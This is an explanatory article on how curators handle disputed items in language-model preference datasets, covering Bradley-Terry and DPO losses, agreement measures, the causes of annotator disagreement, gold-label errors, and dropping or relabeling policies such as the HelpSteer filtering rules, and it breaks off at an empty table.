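# Relabeling, dropping or keeping disputed items in alignment datasets

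## Disputed items in preference data and what can be done with them

Preference data records which of two AI responses people liked better. Developers collect it once a language model can follow instructions, and use it to train the model to give responses like the ones people chose. It covers qualities that no simple rule can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal reasonable. People often disagree about such qualities, so these datasets contain disputed items, where annotators' labels, model judgments or a reference answer conflict. Before training, a curator can drop a disputed item, pick a winner, record the split as a fraction or keep every vote.

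### From a vote to a trained model

Each item in preference data is a preference pair, made up of a prompt, two candidate responses and a label marking which is better. In one pair from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs, the prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and covers factors to consider. The other is 53 words long and leaves the choice to personal taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as an example of a dispute over length.

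Most annotators are paid workers recruited by a vendor. In a typical recent collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people independently judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justified their judgment in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not consult a language model. Much of this detail never reaches training. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even developers who collect judgments on an eight-point scale usually reduce them to a binary signal, with one response chosen and the other rejected.

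In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these pairs to train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. The developer then trains the main language model to produce responses with high rewards. The link between votes and rewards is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model:

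$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two responses, $r(x, y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to that prompt, and $P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers A to B. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a reward 2 higher for response A gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

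To fit the reward model, the developer minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{r,i})\big)$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $y_{c,i}$ and $y_{r,i}$ are the chosen and rejected responses of pair $i$, and $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the reward model $r_\theta$. Training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards, and the pairs that the model currently ranks contrary to their labels influence the update most. This is sensible when the labels are right, but it also means that a mislabeled pair has the most influence when it conflicts most with the rest of the dataset.

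Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective, which rewards good responses and penalizes drifting too far from a starting model. They showed that its best solution ties each reward to the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

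$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Substituting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the language model itself, and minimizing it raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. A disputed label therefore affects the final model whether or not training uses a separate reward model.

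The Bradley-Terry model is simple because it makes some strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four. The two that matter most for disputes are that a single number captures how good a response is and that preferences don't depend on who the annotator is. The formula has no term for the person judging, so although it can represent the fact that 60% of people prefer the long answer about necklaces, it can't represent the fact that people in a hurry prefer the short one.

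### Who disagrees with whom

Annotators can disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as divergent when its annotators picked different winners. They exclude pairs on which everyone chose a tie or only a slight preference. A curator can see such a dispute only if several people judged the same pair and the dataset stores their judgments separately. Many datasets don't meet both conditions. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected at least three ratings of every response, but the first public version merged them, and outsiders could see the disputes only when Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations.

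Annotators can also disagree with a model, and for this one human label is enough. The curator runs a judge (a language model prompted to grade responses) or a reward model over the pair and looks for cases where the rejected response scores higher. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, describe several versions. The simplest measure is the reward gap:

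$$\text{gap} = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

A negative gap means that the model and the annotator disagree. In another version, the curator scores each pair with six public reward models and flags it when more than half, or all, of them rate the rejected response higher. A third version flags a fixed share of the dataset, between 10% and 40%, starting with the lowest gaps. This can easily include pairs with a small positive gap, where the model weakly agrees with the annotator and there is no dispute.

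Yeh and Li define a mislabeled pair as one whose rejected response is "genuinely preferable", and cleaning as removing or correcting such pairs. This works for arithmetic questions, but it is hard to see what answer length would be genuinely preferable for the necklace question. If a model scores the short answer higher, that is mainly evidence that the model and the annotator differ.

In the remaining kind of dispute, an annotator or a model disagrees with a gold label, which the curator treats as the reference answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, created gold labels by having people verify pairs under a strict protocol. The verifiers searched the web to check factual claims, ran any code, and made the final decision themselves. Language models, guided by examples of the human work, then produced a larger set of "silver" labels. The team trained a reward model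 on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. When the model contradicted a gold label, they always treated the gold label as correct and looked for similar pairs to relabel.

How much a gold label should be trusted depends on the item and on who labeled it. MultiPref has judgments from two crowdworkers and two screened experts on every pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) took the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Where the groups disagree, treating either group's judgments as gold makes the other group's unanimous judgments count as errors.

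### Percentage agreement and kappa

The plainest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same answer. Its weakness is that people who answer at random also agree some of the time, and they agree more often when one answer is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each person gave each answer at their own overall rate but assigned the answers to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

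Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe two obstetricians who each classify the same 20 fetal heart traces as abnormal or normal. Both say abnormal on 6 traces, both say normal on 11, and they differ on 3, so their observed agreement is $p_o = 17/20 = 0.85$. One says abnormal 30% of the time and the other 45%, so they would agree by chance with probability $0.30 \times 0.45 + 0.70 \times 0.55 = 0.52$. Kappa is $(0.85 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52) \approx 0.69$. The same arithmetic applies to preference pairs, with "A is better" and "B is better" as the labels.

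Agreement among more than two raters can be defined in several ways. A researcher could require everyone to agree or accept a majority, but the usual choice is to average over all pairs of raters. Five raters form ten pairs. If they split 3 to 2, three pairs agree within the majority and one within the minority, so agreement is 40%, even though the item counts as settled by the majority standard.

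Graded scales need one more adjustment. The HelpSteer datasets come with a weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalizes large differences in score much more than small ones. This suits a rating scale, but for preference labels it doesn't separate disagreement about which response is better from disagreement about how much better it is. If one annotator slightly prefers A and another slightly prefers B, the penalty is no larger than if both prefer A, one slightly and the other strongly.

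A published kappa also describes only the judgments kept after filtering. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa for helpfulness of 0.465 in the initial collection. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest and kept only the three closest ratings of each response. It reached 0.791 after they dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose ratings were still far apart. In total, they and their vendor excluded about half of the annotations. Zhang and colleagues put excluded annotations back, derived preferences from the differences in score, and got 0.389. Agreement on preferences is slightly different from agreement on ratings, but filtering probably explains much of the gap between the two results. HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.890, also calculated after filtering that kept the three closest judgments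 per pair and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart.

### One pair, five votes

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes two options for a developer when labels conflict. The developer can use a training method that accepts the conflicting labels as they are, or first merge them into a single target, either hard (one winner) or soft (a distribution over the answers). In practice, the curator can also discard the item or ask someone new to rule on it.

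Suppose five annotators judge the necklace pair. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 prefer the long response, A, and annotators 4 and 5 prefer the short one, B.

| Policy | Rows in the training set | What the rows record |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | 0 | Nothing |
| Majority relabeling | 1 | A chosen, B rejected |
| Expert ruling for the minority side | 1 | B chosen, A rejected |
| Flipping by a model | 1 | B chosen, A rejected |
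| Soft label | 1 | A over B, with a target of 0.6 |
| Annotator-level labels | 5 | Annotators 1, 2 and 3: A chosen. Annotators 4 and 5: B chosen |

Dropping and majority relabeling need no new judgment. An expert ruling is a form of adjudication, in which a further human judgment settles the label. Here the expert agrees with the two annotators in the majority. Flipping reverses the majority label by swapping the responses, because a judge or reward model scored B higher. Neither row shows how its label was decided, so unless the curator logs the source of each label, nobody can later tell an expert's considered ruling from an automatic swap.

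The soft label is the share of annotators who preferred A. For HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes marking the response with more than half of the votes as chosen and recording its share of the votes. If the vote had gone 2 to 3, B would be the chosen response and the target would still be 0.6. Keeping all five rows also preserves the annotators' names, provided that the training method uses them. Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models on every annotation as a separate example. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the five necklace rows would receive three votes for A and two for B, but not the names of the annotators who cast them.

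Curators whose datasets have only one label per pair can't use all six options, because they can't count votes or compute vote shares. They can only drop, adjudicate or flip disputed items, unless someone pays for more annotations or has a model estimate the shares.

One question about any policy for disputed items is whether it improves the trained model compared with training on the unchanged data. Answering it takes experiments, and the result can differ depending on whether they measure a reward model's accuracy or the quality of a language model's responses.

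The policies also differ in whose judgments they remove. Majority relabeling removes those of annotators 4 and 5, the expert ruling overrides the three who outnumbered them, and dropping the item removes all five. If annotators 4 and 5 clicked the wrong button, removing their votes does no harm. If they consistently prefer short answers, majority relabeling will remove that preference from pair after pair. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites work by Davani and colleagues on how majority voting can erase important differences between annotators. Lambert still considers it an open question in the field whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or as signal.

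The policies also differ in whether a curator can reverse them. Anyone with the five annotator-level rows can later compute the majority label or the 0.6 share who chose it, or drop the pair, but the two dissenting labels can't be recovered from the majority label alone.

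## Why annotators, models and gold labels disagree

Two annotators may disagree about a pair because their tastes differ or because one of them misread the prompt. The votes look the same in both cases, but the curator should respond differently. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement over safety labels, each needing a different response. Some annotators misunderstand the task, which calls for better training and quality control. Some rules are ambiguous and need clearer wording. Some annotators hold different values, so the developer has to decide whose views to represent. A majority vote treats all three cases alike. Oesterling and colleagues add that ambiguity and value differences can be hard to separate, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values.

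### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues measured how common disputes are in two datasets and then looked for their causes. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and the weighted kappa is only 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. On that basis, 24% of pairs diverge, and the kappa is 0.389.

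Divergence is a fairly loose standard, since one strong vote for A and one weak vote for B are enough. Pairs with significant preferences on both sides make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, even though HelpSteer2 has fewer disputes overall.

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputes from each dataset and sorted them into ten categories.

| Class | What the dispute is about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
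|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

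Some disagreements arise because the prompt is underspecified. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response describes itself as a robust, scalable database, and the other prints a command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Other disagreements are about safety. One dispute in MultiPref is over two responses about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other rejects the idea.

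The categories overlap. The percentages add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, so the average dispute has about 1.6 causes. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new disputes from each dataset, and their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This matters for training because the ordinary reward models they tested picked clear winners even on diverging pairs. The taxonomy only partly supports the conclusion. The researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, and a difference in length between two answers doesn't prove that length decided the votes. The taxonomy also has no category for an annotator who clicked the wrong button. The "errors" in the table are faults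 in the responses, so the 14% and 24% are not rates of wrong labels. If a response contains a false claim, one annotator may have missed it, which is a labeling mistake, or both may have noticed it and disagreed about how much it mattered.

Following the same annotators across many items gives better evidence of stable tastes. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared pairs of stories overall and on separate qualities. For six of the seven, the quality that best matched their overall choices had a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, far above chance. Some put clarity first and others emotional immediacy. When one story was clearly better, all seven agreed. These kappas may be somewhat inflated, because an annotator who has already picked a favorite may rate its qualities more generously.

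Experts disagree too. Jha found that the two screened experts on a MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

### When there is no settled preference

Annotators may disagree because some of them have no real preference, not only because their preferences differ. Survey researchers have doubted that people always hold the opinions they report since the 1960s, when Philip Converse asked people the same political questions at different times and found that many gave close to random answers. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and an annotator who must choose between two responses is in a similar position. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They propose four types of annotator response, each with its own test and handling.

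| Type | What produces the label | Evidence for it | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The task demands an answer, but the annotator has no preference | Repeated ratings vary widely on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude or downweight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Ratings change with wording or context | Improve how the task elicits judgments, and interpret with caution |
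| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task, or the task is flawed | Ratings suggest confusion or inattention, or people read the criteria differently | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real taste or value | Ratings stay consistent over time and across wordings | Train on it, with methods that allow for several views |

The clearest examples of inconsistent ratings come from PRISM, a dataset in which some people rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to see what preference these scores could express. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. This annotator could have had a reason each time, since the answer might seem balanced one day and evasive another. Ghafouri and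 colleagues classified 44 such inconsistencies and attributed 57% to non-attitudes, 32% to constructed preferences, 9% to measurement artifacts and 2% (one case) to a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so we can't infer from these shares how many labels overall reflect no preference.

PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, includes ratings of differently worded prompts with the same meaning. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Most people were more consistent, with about 71% of rating pairs differing by 15 points or less and 17% differing by more than 30.

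Consistency tests don't detect when annotators interpret a question differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", so their disagreement can look like a difference in taste. Some consistent disputes may therefore call for better instructions rather than a model that represents both sides. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to identify these differences in interpretation.

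Both datasets use 100-point scales, and a rating can drift by 20 points without changing which of two responses is preferred. There is less direct evidence on pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it only slightly better.

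A simple calculation shows how much disagreement this could produce. Suppose everyone leans toward the same response and picks it with probability $p$, independently each time. The chance that one person makes the same choice twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.8.$$

Four such people would all choose the same response with probability $0.8^4 + 0.2^4 \approx 0.41$, so they would split on about 59% of pairs despite having identical preferences. This isn't an estimate for MultiPref, because the calculation ignores ties, relies on a tiny sample of personalized answers, and counts weak disagreements that Zhang and colleagues exclude. But it does mean that a split vote is poor evidence that annotators' tastes differ unless someone has also checked whether the annotators agree with themselves.

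Annotators' written justifications, like those in HelpSteer3-Preference, may not be a reliable record of why they voted as they did. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between AI responses and then justified their choices. On 200 occasions, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and many wrote reasons for preferring the rejected response. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so some participants may have trusted it, and their original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary.

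### Errors and legitimate variation

Another approach is to let annotators reconsider their own labels. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural language inference, where annotators decide whether a statement follows from a text (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Four annotators labeled 500 items and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had given it rejected all of their own reasons for it.

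In one item, the text says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the statement to be judged against it says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives no maximum. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, and both later rejected their own reasons. Two colleagues had accepted the reason for contradiction, so peer review would have kept a label that the annotator who chose it later rejected.

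Annotators stood by 88.6% of their reasons. Removing the rest raised Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure for any number of annotators, from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Errors therefore explain part of the disagreement, but much of it remains after people have reconsidered. The items came from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so they are more like the disputed items a curator faces than like a typical dataset. A second look can also go wrong, since people can defer to a colleague's argument or defend a bad one of their own.

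Automatic methods had trouble telling errors from unusual but valid labels. GPT-4, the best model in the test, ranked all 878 labels by how likely they were to be wrong. Of its top 100, 46 were errors, and at least 43 were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer. Dropping or correcting all 100 would have removed about as many valid labels as errors. Newer models may do better. *EVADE* (2025) has language models write the reasons as well as check them.

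Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to estimate how much each source contributes to disagreement. They model the tendency of annotator $i$ to label item $j$ correctly on occasion $t$ as

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ stands for the item's true label, $\beta_j$ is the effect of its difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's general tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is passing noise such as tiredness. If annotators can have different but equally valid readings, $\mu_j$ becomes $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, with a personal deviation for each annotator and item.

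Whether ambiguous items have more errors depends on how error is defined. When labels were judged against the consensus, the odds of error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others, though this is partly circular because the researchers derived ambiguity from the annotations themselves. When labels were judged against each annotator's own later verdict, the odds were lower for ambiguous items (0.68 times as high), and people tended to stand by the labels that others disputed.

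Chew and colleagues also modeled how often annotators accepted one another's reasons. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items and 0.23 for particular combinations of judge and labeler. They conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared one. A mixture of the two seems a safer reading, because items mattered nearly as much as judges, and judges can differ in strictness without reading the text differently. Their advice is still useful. They suggest clarifying the items and training on a consensus label when item difficulty explains most of the variance, and preserving the separate judgments when differences between annotators do.

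### Disagreement with models

A model may disagree with a human label because the label is wrong, but often it disagrees because the item is hard to label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested this on texts that three people had labeled. Language models agreed with one person's label much less often when the other two people had disagreed, and they also disagreed more with each other on those texts. A curator who changes labels whenever a model disagrees will therefore tend to change them on items that people also disagreed about.

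Model judgments can also be unreliable. Jha asked three open-weight judges to compare pairs of MultiPref responses in both orders, and they reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs. When only the output format changed, one judge agreed with its earlier answers on just 47% of items. All three agreed with crowdworkers more than with experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, while a group of AI annotators agreed with the experts about 64% of the time. Newer models may well score higher, but a model's judgment still needs checking before it overrides a person's.

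### When the gold label is wrong

Gold labels contain mistakes too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for them in seven benchmarks, including four that developers use to evaluate reward models and judges. They collected answers from 114 models and estimated each model's overall ability. Normally, stronger models are more likely to match the gold label. If they are less likely to match it than weaker ones, the label is suspect. The probability that model $m$ matches the gold label of item $i$ is

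$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, $a_i$ sets how sharply the probability changes with ability, and $c_i$ and $d_i$ are the probabilities for very weak and very strong models. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, and flagged it if the second version fit better.

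This method flagged 874 of about 21,000 items. Roughly 81% of these were mislabeled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the rest. A strong language model made these judgments after evaluating other models' arguments, so errors common to all the models could go unnoticed.

Many gold-label errors came from mechanical labeling rules. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the gold answer incorrectly states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors carried over from older datasets. Some items have no single best answer. In one geometry problem, both responses correctly give 37° and differ only in layout.

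The flagged share was 1% to 3% in the math parts of RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, and 32% in its hardest chat subset. The benchmark's builders made the wrong answers in that subset by inserting factual errors, then paired brief correct answers with detailed wrong ones. The models often preferred the detailed answer. Whether the gold label is mistaken depends on how serious the error is and how much the extra detail is worth, so some of these "mislabels" look like disputes about criteria.

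*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) checked the gold labels of the 50 RewardBench items that its ten best models most often got wrong. Three senior PhD students labeled each item, and the majority agreed with the gold label 98% of the time. The sample is small, but it shows that reward models can fail on the same item because they share a weakness. Land and Bikel acknowledge a similar limit on their method for flagging items. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the pattern is identical to that of a bad label. They recommend using the flags to decide which items people should review, not to relabel items automatically.

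### From causes to policies

The table below matches each cause with the policy that seems to suit it. A disputed item can fit several rows, because disputes often have more than one cause. These matches are hypotheses. For example, even when a dispute clearly comes from taste, a model may not learn more from five separate labels than from one.

| Cause of the dispute | Evidence for it | Candidate policy |
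|---|---|---|
| An annotator slipped or misread the pair | The annotator rejects the label on a second look | Relabel by vote or adjudication |
| The annotator has no preference | Choices change between sessions, and the responses give little reason to prefer either | Drop the pair, or use a soft label near 0.5 |
| The preference depends on wording or order | Choices change when the same content appears differently | Collect new judgments with a better design, and use a soft label until then |
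| The instructions are unclear | Annotators apply different meanings of a term such as "helpful" | Clarify the instructions, then adjudicate |
| Annotators differ in taste or values | Each is consistent and stands by the choice | Keep annotator-level labels, or use a soft label if training can't use annotators' identities |
| The model judge is biased or wrong | Its verdict changes when the responses swap places | Keep the human label, or adjudicate |
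| The gold label is wrong | Stronger models increasingly reject it, and human reviewers confirm the problem | Correct the gold label before flipping other labels to match it |

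## Dropping disputed pairs or inconsistent annotators

Dropping is the simplest policy for a disputed pair, because the curator needs no new judgment and doesn't have to decide who was right. It can improve a dataset even when most of the dropped labels are correct. Suppose a share $e$ of all labels is wrong, the curator drops a share $f$ of the pairs, and a share $q$ of the dropped labels is wrong (this is the flag precision). The error rate among the remaining labels is

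$$\frac{e - fq}{1 - f}$$

which is below $e$ whenever $q > e$. The flags only have to beat a random choice. If 20% of labels are wrong and the curator drops a quarter of the pairs with a flag precision of 40%, the error rate falls to 13%. Flipping the same pairs would raise it to 25%, because it would correct 10% of the dataset and spoil 15%. The formula ignores the cost of losing correct labels, and it assumes that every pair has a right answer.

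### Requiring full agreement

The strictest rule keeps a pair only if every annotator picked the same response. Suppose three annotators each pick the better response 80% of the time, independently. All three pick the better response on 51.2% of pairs and the worse one on 0.8%, so the rule keeps 52% of the pairs, and 98.5% of the kept labels are right. If the whole dataset were labeled by majority vote instead, 89.6% of the labels would be right.

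Now suppose that neither response is better and 80% of people simply prefer A. The votes look the same, and 98.5% of the surviving labels favor A. In general, if a share $p$ of people prefers A and the curator requires $n$ annotators to agree, the share of surviving labels that favor A is

$$\frac{p^n}{p^n + (1-p)^n} = \sigma\left(n \log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A Bradley-Terry model that fits these labels perfectly has a reward gap $n$ times as large as one that fits the whole population. So when annotators disagree because their tastes differ, a full-consensus rule makes the reward model much too confident about what people want.

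The same rule works with language models as judges. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a preference dataset for grammar correction that includes a pair only if three model judgments all agree. To check the filter, four people judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the dropped ones. They reached a consensus on 62% of the kept pairs but only 38% of the dropped ones. Where they did, the models' label matched theirs on 24 of 31 kept pairs and 11 of 19 dropped ones. The kept labels therefore matched people's more often, but the filter also removed 11 labels that people agreed with and left in 7 that they rejected. Requiring unanimity also can't remove a bias that all the judges share. On pairs that compared a rewritten sentence with one that wasn't rewritten, people chose the rewrite 83.3% of the time and the models 66.7%.

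Checking some of the dropped pairs by hand shows whether each filter is worth using. *PADMÉ* (2026) does this for synthetic pairs meant to test evaluators of AI agents. Two successive filters raised the share of labels that matched a human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%. Only 14 of the 36 pairs rejected by the first filter had matching labels, so dropping them helped. Of the 10 rejected by the second filter, 8 had matching labels, which is close to the rate among the pairs that stayed. Ten pairs are too few to show that the second filter is useless, but they give no reason to think it helps.

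### Agreement thresholds in the HelpSteer releases

A looser rule drops only the pairs with the most disagreement. For HelpSteer2, three annotators rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and two more rated it if those ratings differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest ratings and dropped both responses to a prompt if those three still differed by more than two points for either response. They chose this threshold to balance keeping data against reducing noise, and acknowledged that some differences came from personal preference rather than misunderstanding. The public dataset has about 10,000 pairs, while the full collection that Zhang and colleagues later studied has about 12,000.

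The annotators also compared the two responses directly, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, applied a similar rule to these comparisons. The scale is the one from −3 to 3 that HelpSteer3-Preference later used. It has no zero, so nobody could vote for a tie. The team processed each pair in three steps:

1. They kept the three votes closest to each other. For votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3, these are −1, 2 and 3.
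2. They dropped the pair if the three votes spanned more than two points. In this example they span four, so the pair goes. This step removed 10% of the pairs.
3. They averaged the three votes, rounded to the nearest whole number and dropped the pair if the result was zero, as it is for −1, −1 and 1. This removed another 22% of what was left.

This left 7,118 pairs, or roughly 70% of the collection. Although the rule allows votes to differ by two points, a pair with three retained votes reaches the training set only if all three are on the same side. The scale has no zero, so votes on opposite sides can be within two points of each other only if they are all −1 or 1. Three such votes always average to zero after rounding, which excludes the pair.

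A pair can stay in the dataset without consensus among everyone who voted, because the first step removes dissenting votes before the second step measures disagreement. Suppose the five annotators of the necklace pair vote −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The first step keeps the three closest votes, −2, −2 and −1, so the pair stays in the dataset with a label of −2 and no sign that two annotators disagreed.

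Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the third. Like the other HelpSteer kappas, the higher figures measure agreement only among the votes left after filtering.

Wang and colleagues used the same steps for HelpSteer3-Preference, reasoning that a large remaining disagreement suggests either that the task is too subjective or that some annotators missed something important. However, if even one annotator voted that neither response was valid, they removed the whole pair instead of only that vote, as before. They also kept pairs with a zero average in the public release, although they didn't train their own reward models on them. Releasing these pairs seems like better practice, because other developers can then decide whether to use them.

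Excluding zeros affects some parts of HelpSteer3-Preference more than others. In the multilingual part, the most common average is close to zero, while in the general, science and coding parts the averages cluster around −2 and 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could be because the multilingual annotators came from a different vendor and hedged more often, or because the multilingual prompts were easier. If the vendor is the reason, excluding zeros drops more multilingual pairs because of how their annotators use the scale.

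### Dropping by reward gap or committee vote

If a dataset has only one label per pair, the curator has to use a model to identify disputed pairs. One rule is to calculate the reward gap for every pair and drop the $p$% of pairs with the lowest gaps. Yeh and Li tested a version in which the curator trains eight models on the dataset with different random seeds and averages their gaps. This needs no outside judge, but the models are trained on the same labels they are used to check, so they may learn any systematic errors in those labels.

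An outside reward model avoids that problem, and its scores will usually conflict with many of the labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that one such model scored the rejected response higher on a non-negligible share of pairs in most task categories of the open DPO datasets it covers. The paper recommends filtering by reward for this reason. Filtering would make the dataset smaller and more consistent with the reward model, but a conflict between score and label doesn't show which one is wrong.

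Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, instead dropped the pairs with the smallest absolute gaps. Suppose four pairs have gaps of −3, −0.2, 0.1 and 2, where a negative gap means the model's scores contradict the label. Dropping the lowest half removes the pairs at −3 and −0.2. Lin and colleagues' rule removes the pairs at −0.2 and 0.1 but keeps the pair at −3, where the scores contradict the label most strongly. Their rule removes near-ties, many of which aren't disputes.

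Lin and colleagues justify this with the Bradley-Terry model. If a share $p$ of people would choose the preferred response, the ideal loss would weight that choice by $p$ and the opposite one by $1-p$, but a dataset with one label per pair puts all the weight on one side. For a pair with reward gap $\Delta$, the two losses differ by $(1-p)\Delta$. They conclude that this difference is smallest in datasets with large and uniform gaps. Their derivation treats $p$ and $\Delta$ as unrelated, even though they estimate $p$ from $\Delta$. Substituting $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ gives a difference of zero for an exact tie and a maximum at a gap of about 1.3, so the derivation doesn't justify dropping near-ties in particular.

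The experiments are more convincing. GPT-4 judged each of 512 pairs 12 times. The pairs came from Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on fewer than half of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps, and on 83% in the fifth with the largest. Lin and colleagues then trained models on between 40% and 100% of the data, and compared each filtered set with a random set of the same size. The table shows the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the one annotators chose, with the share of data used in brackets.

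| Model | Full data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
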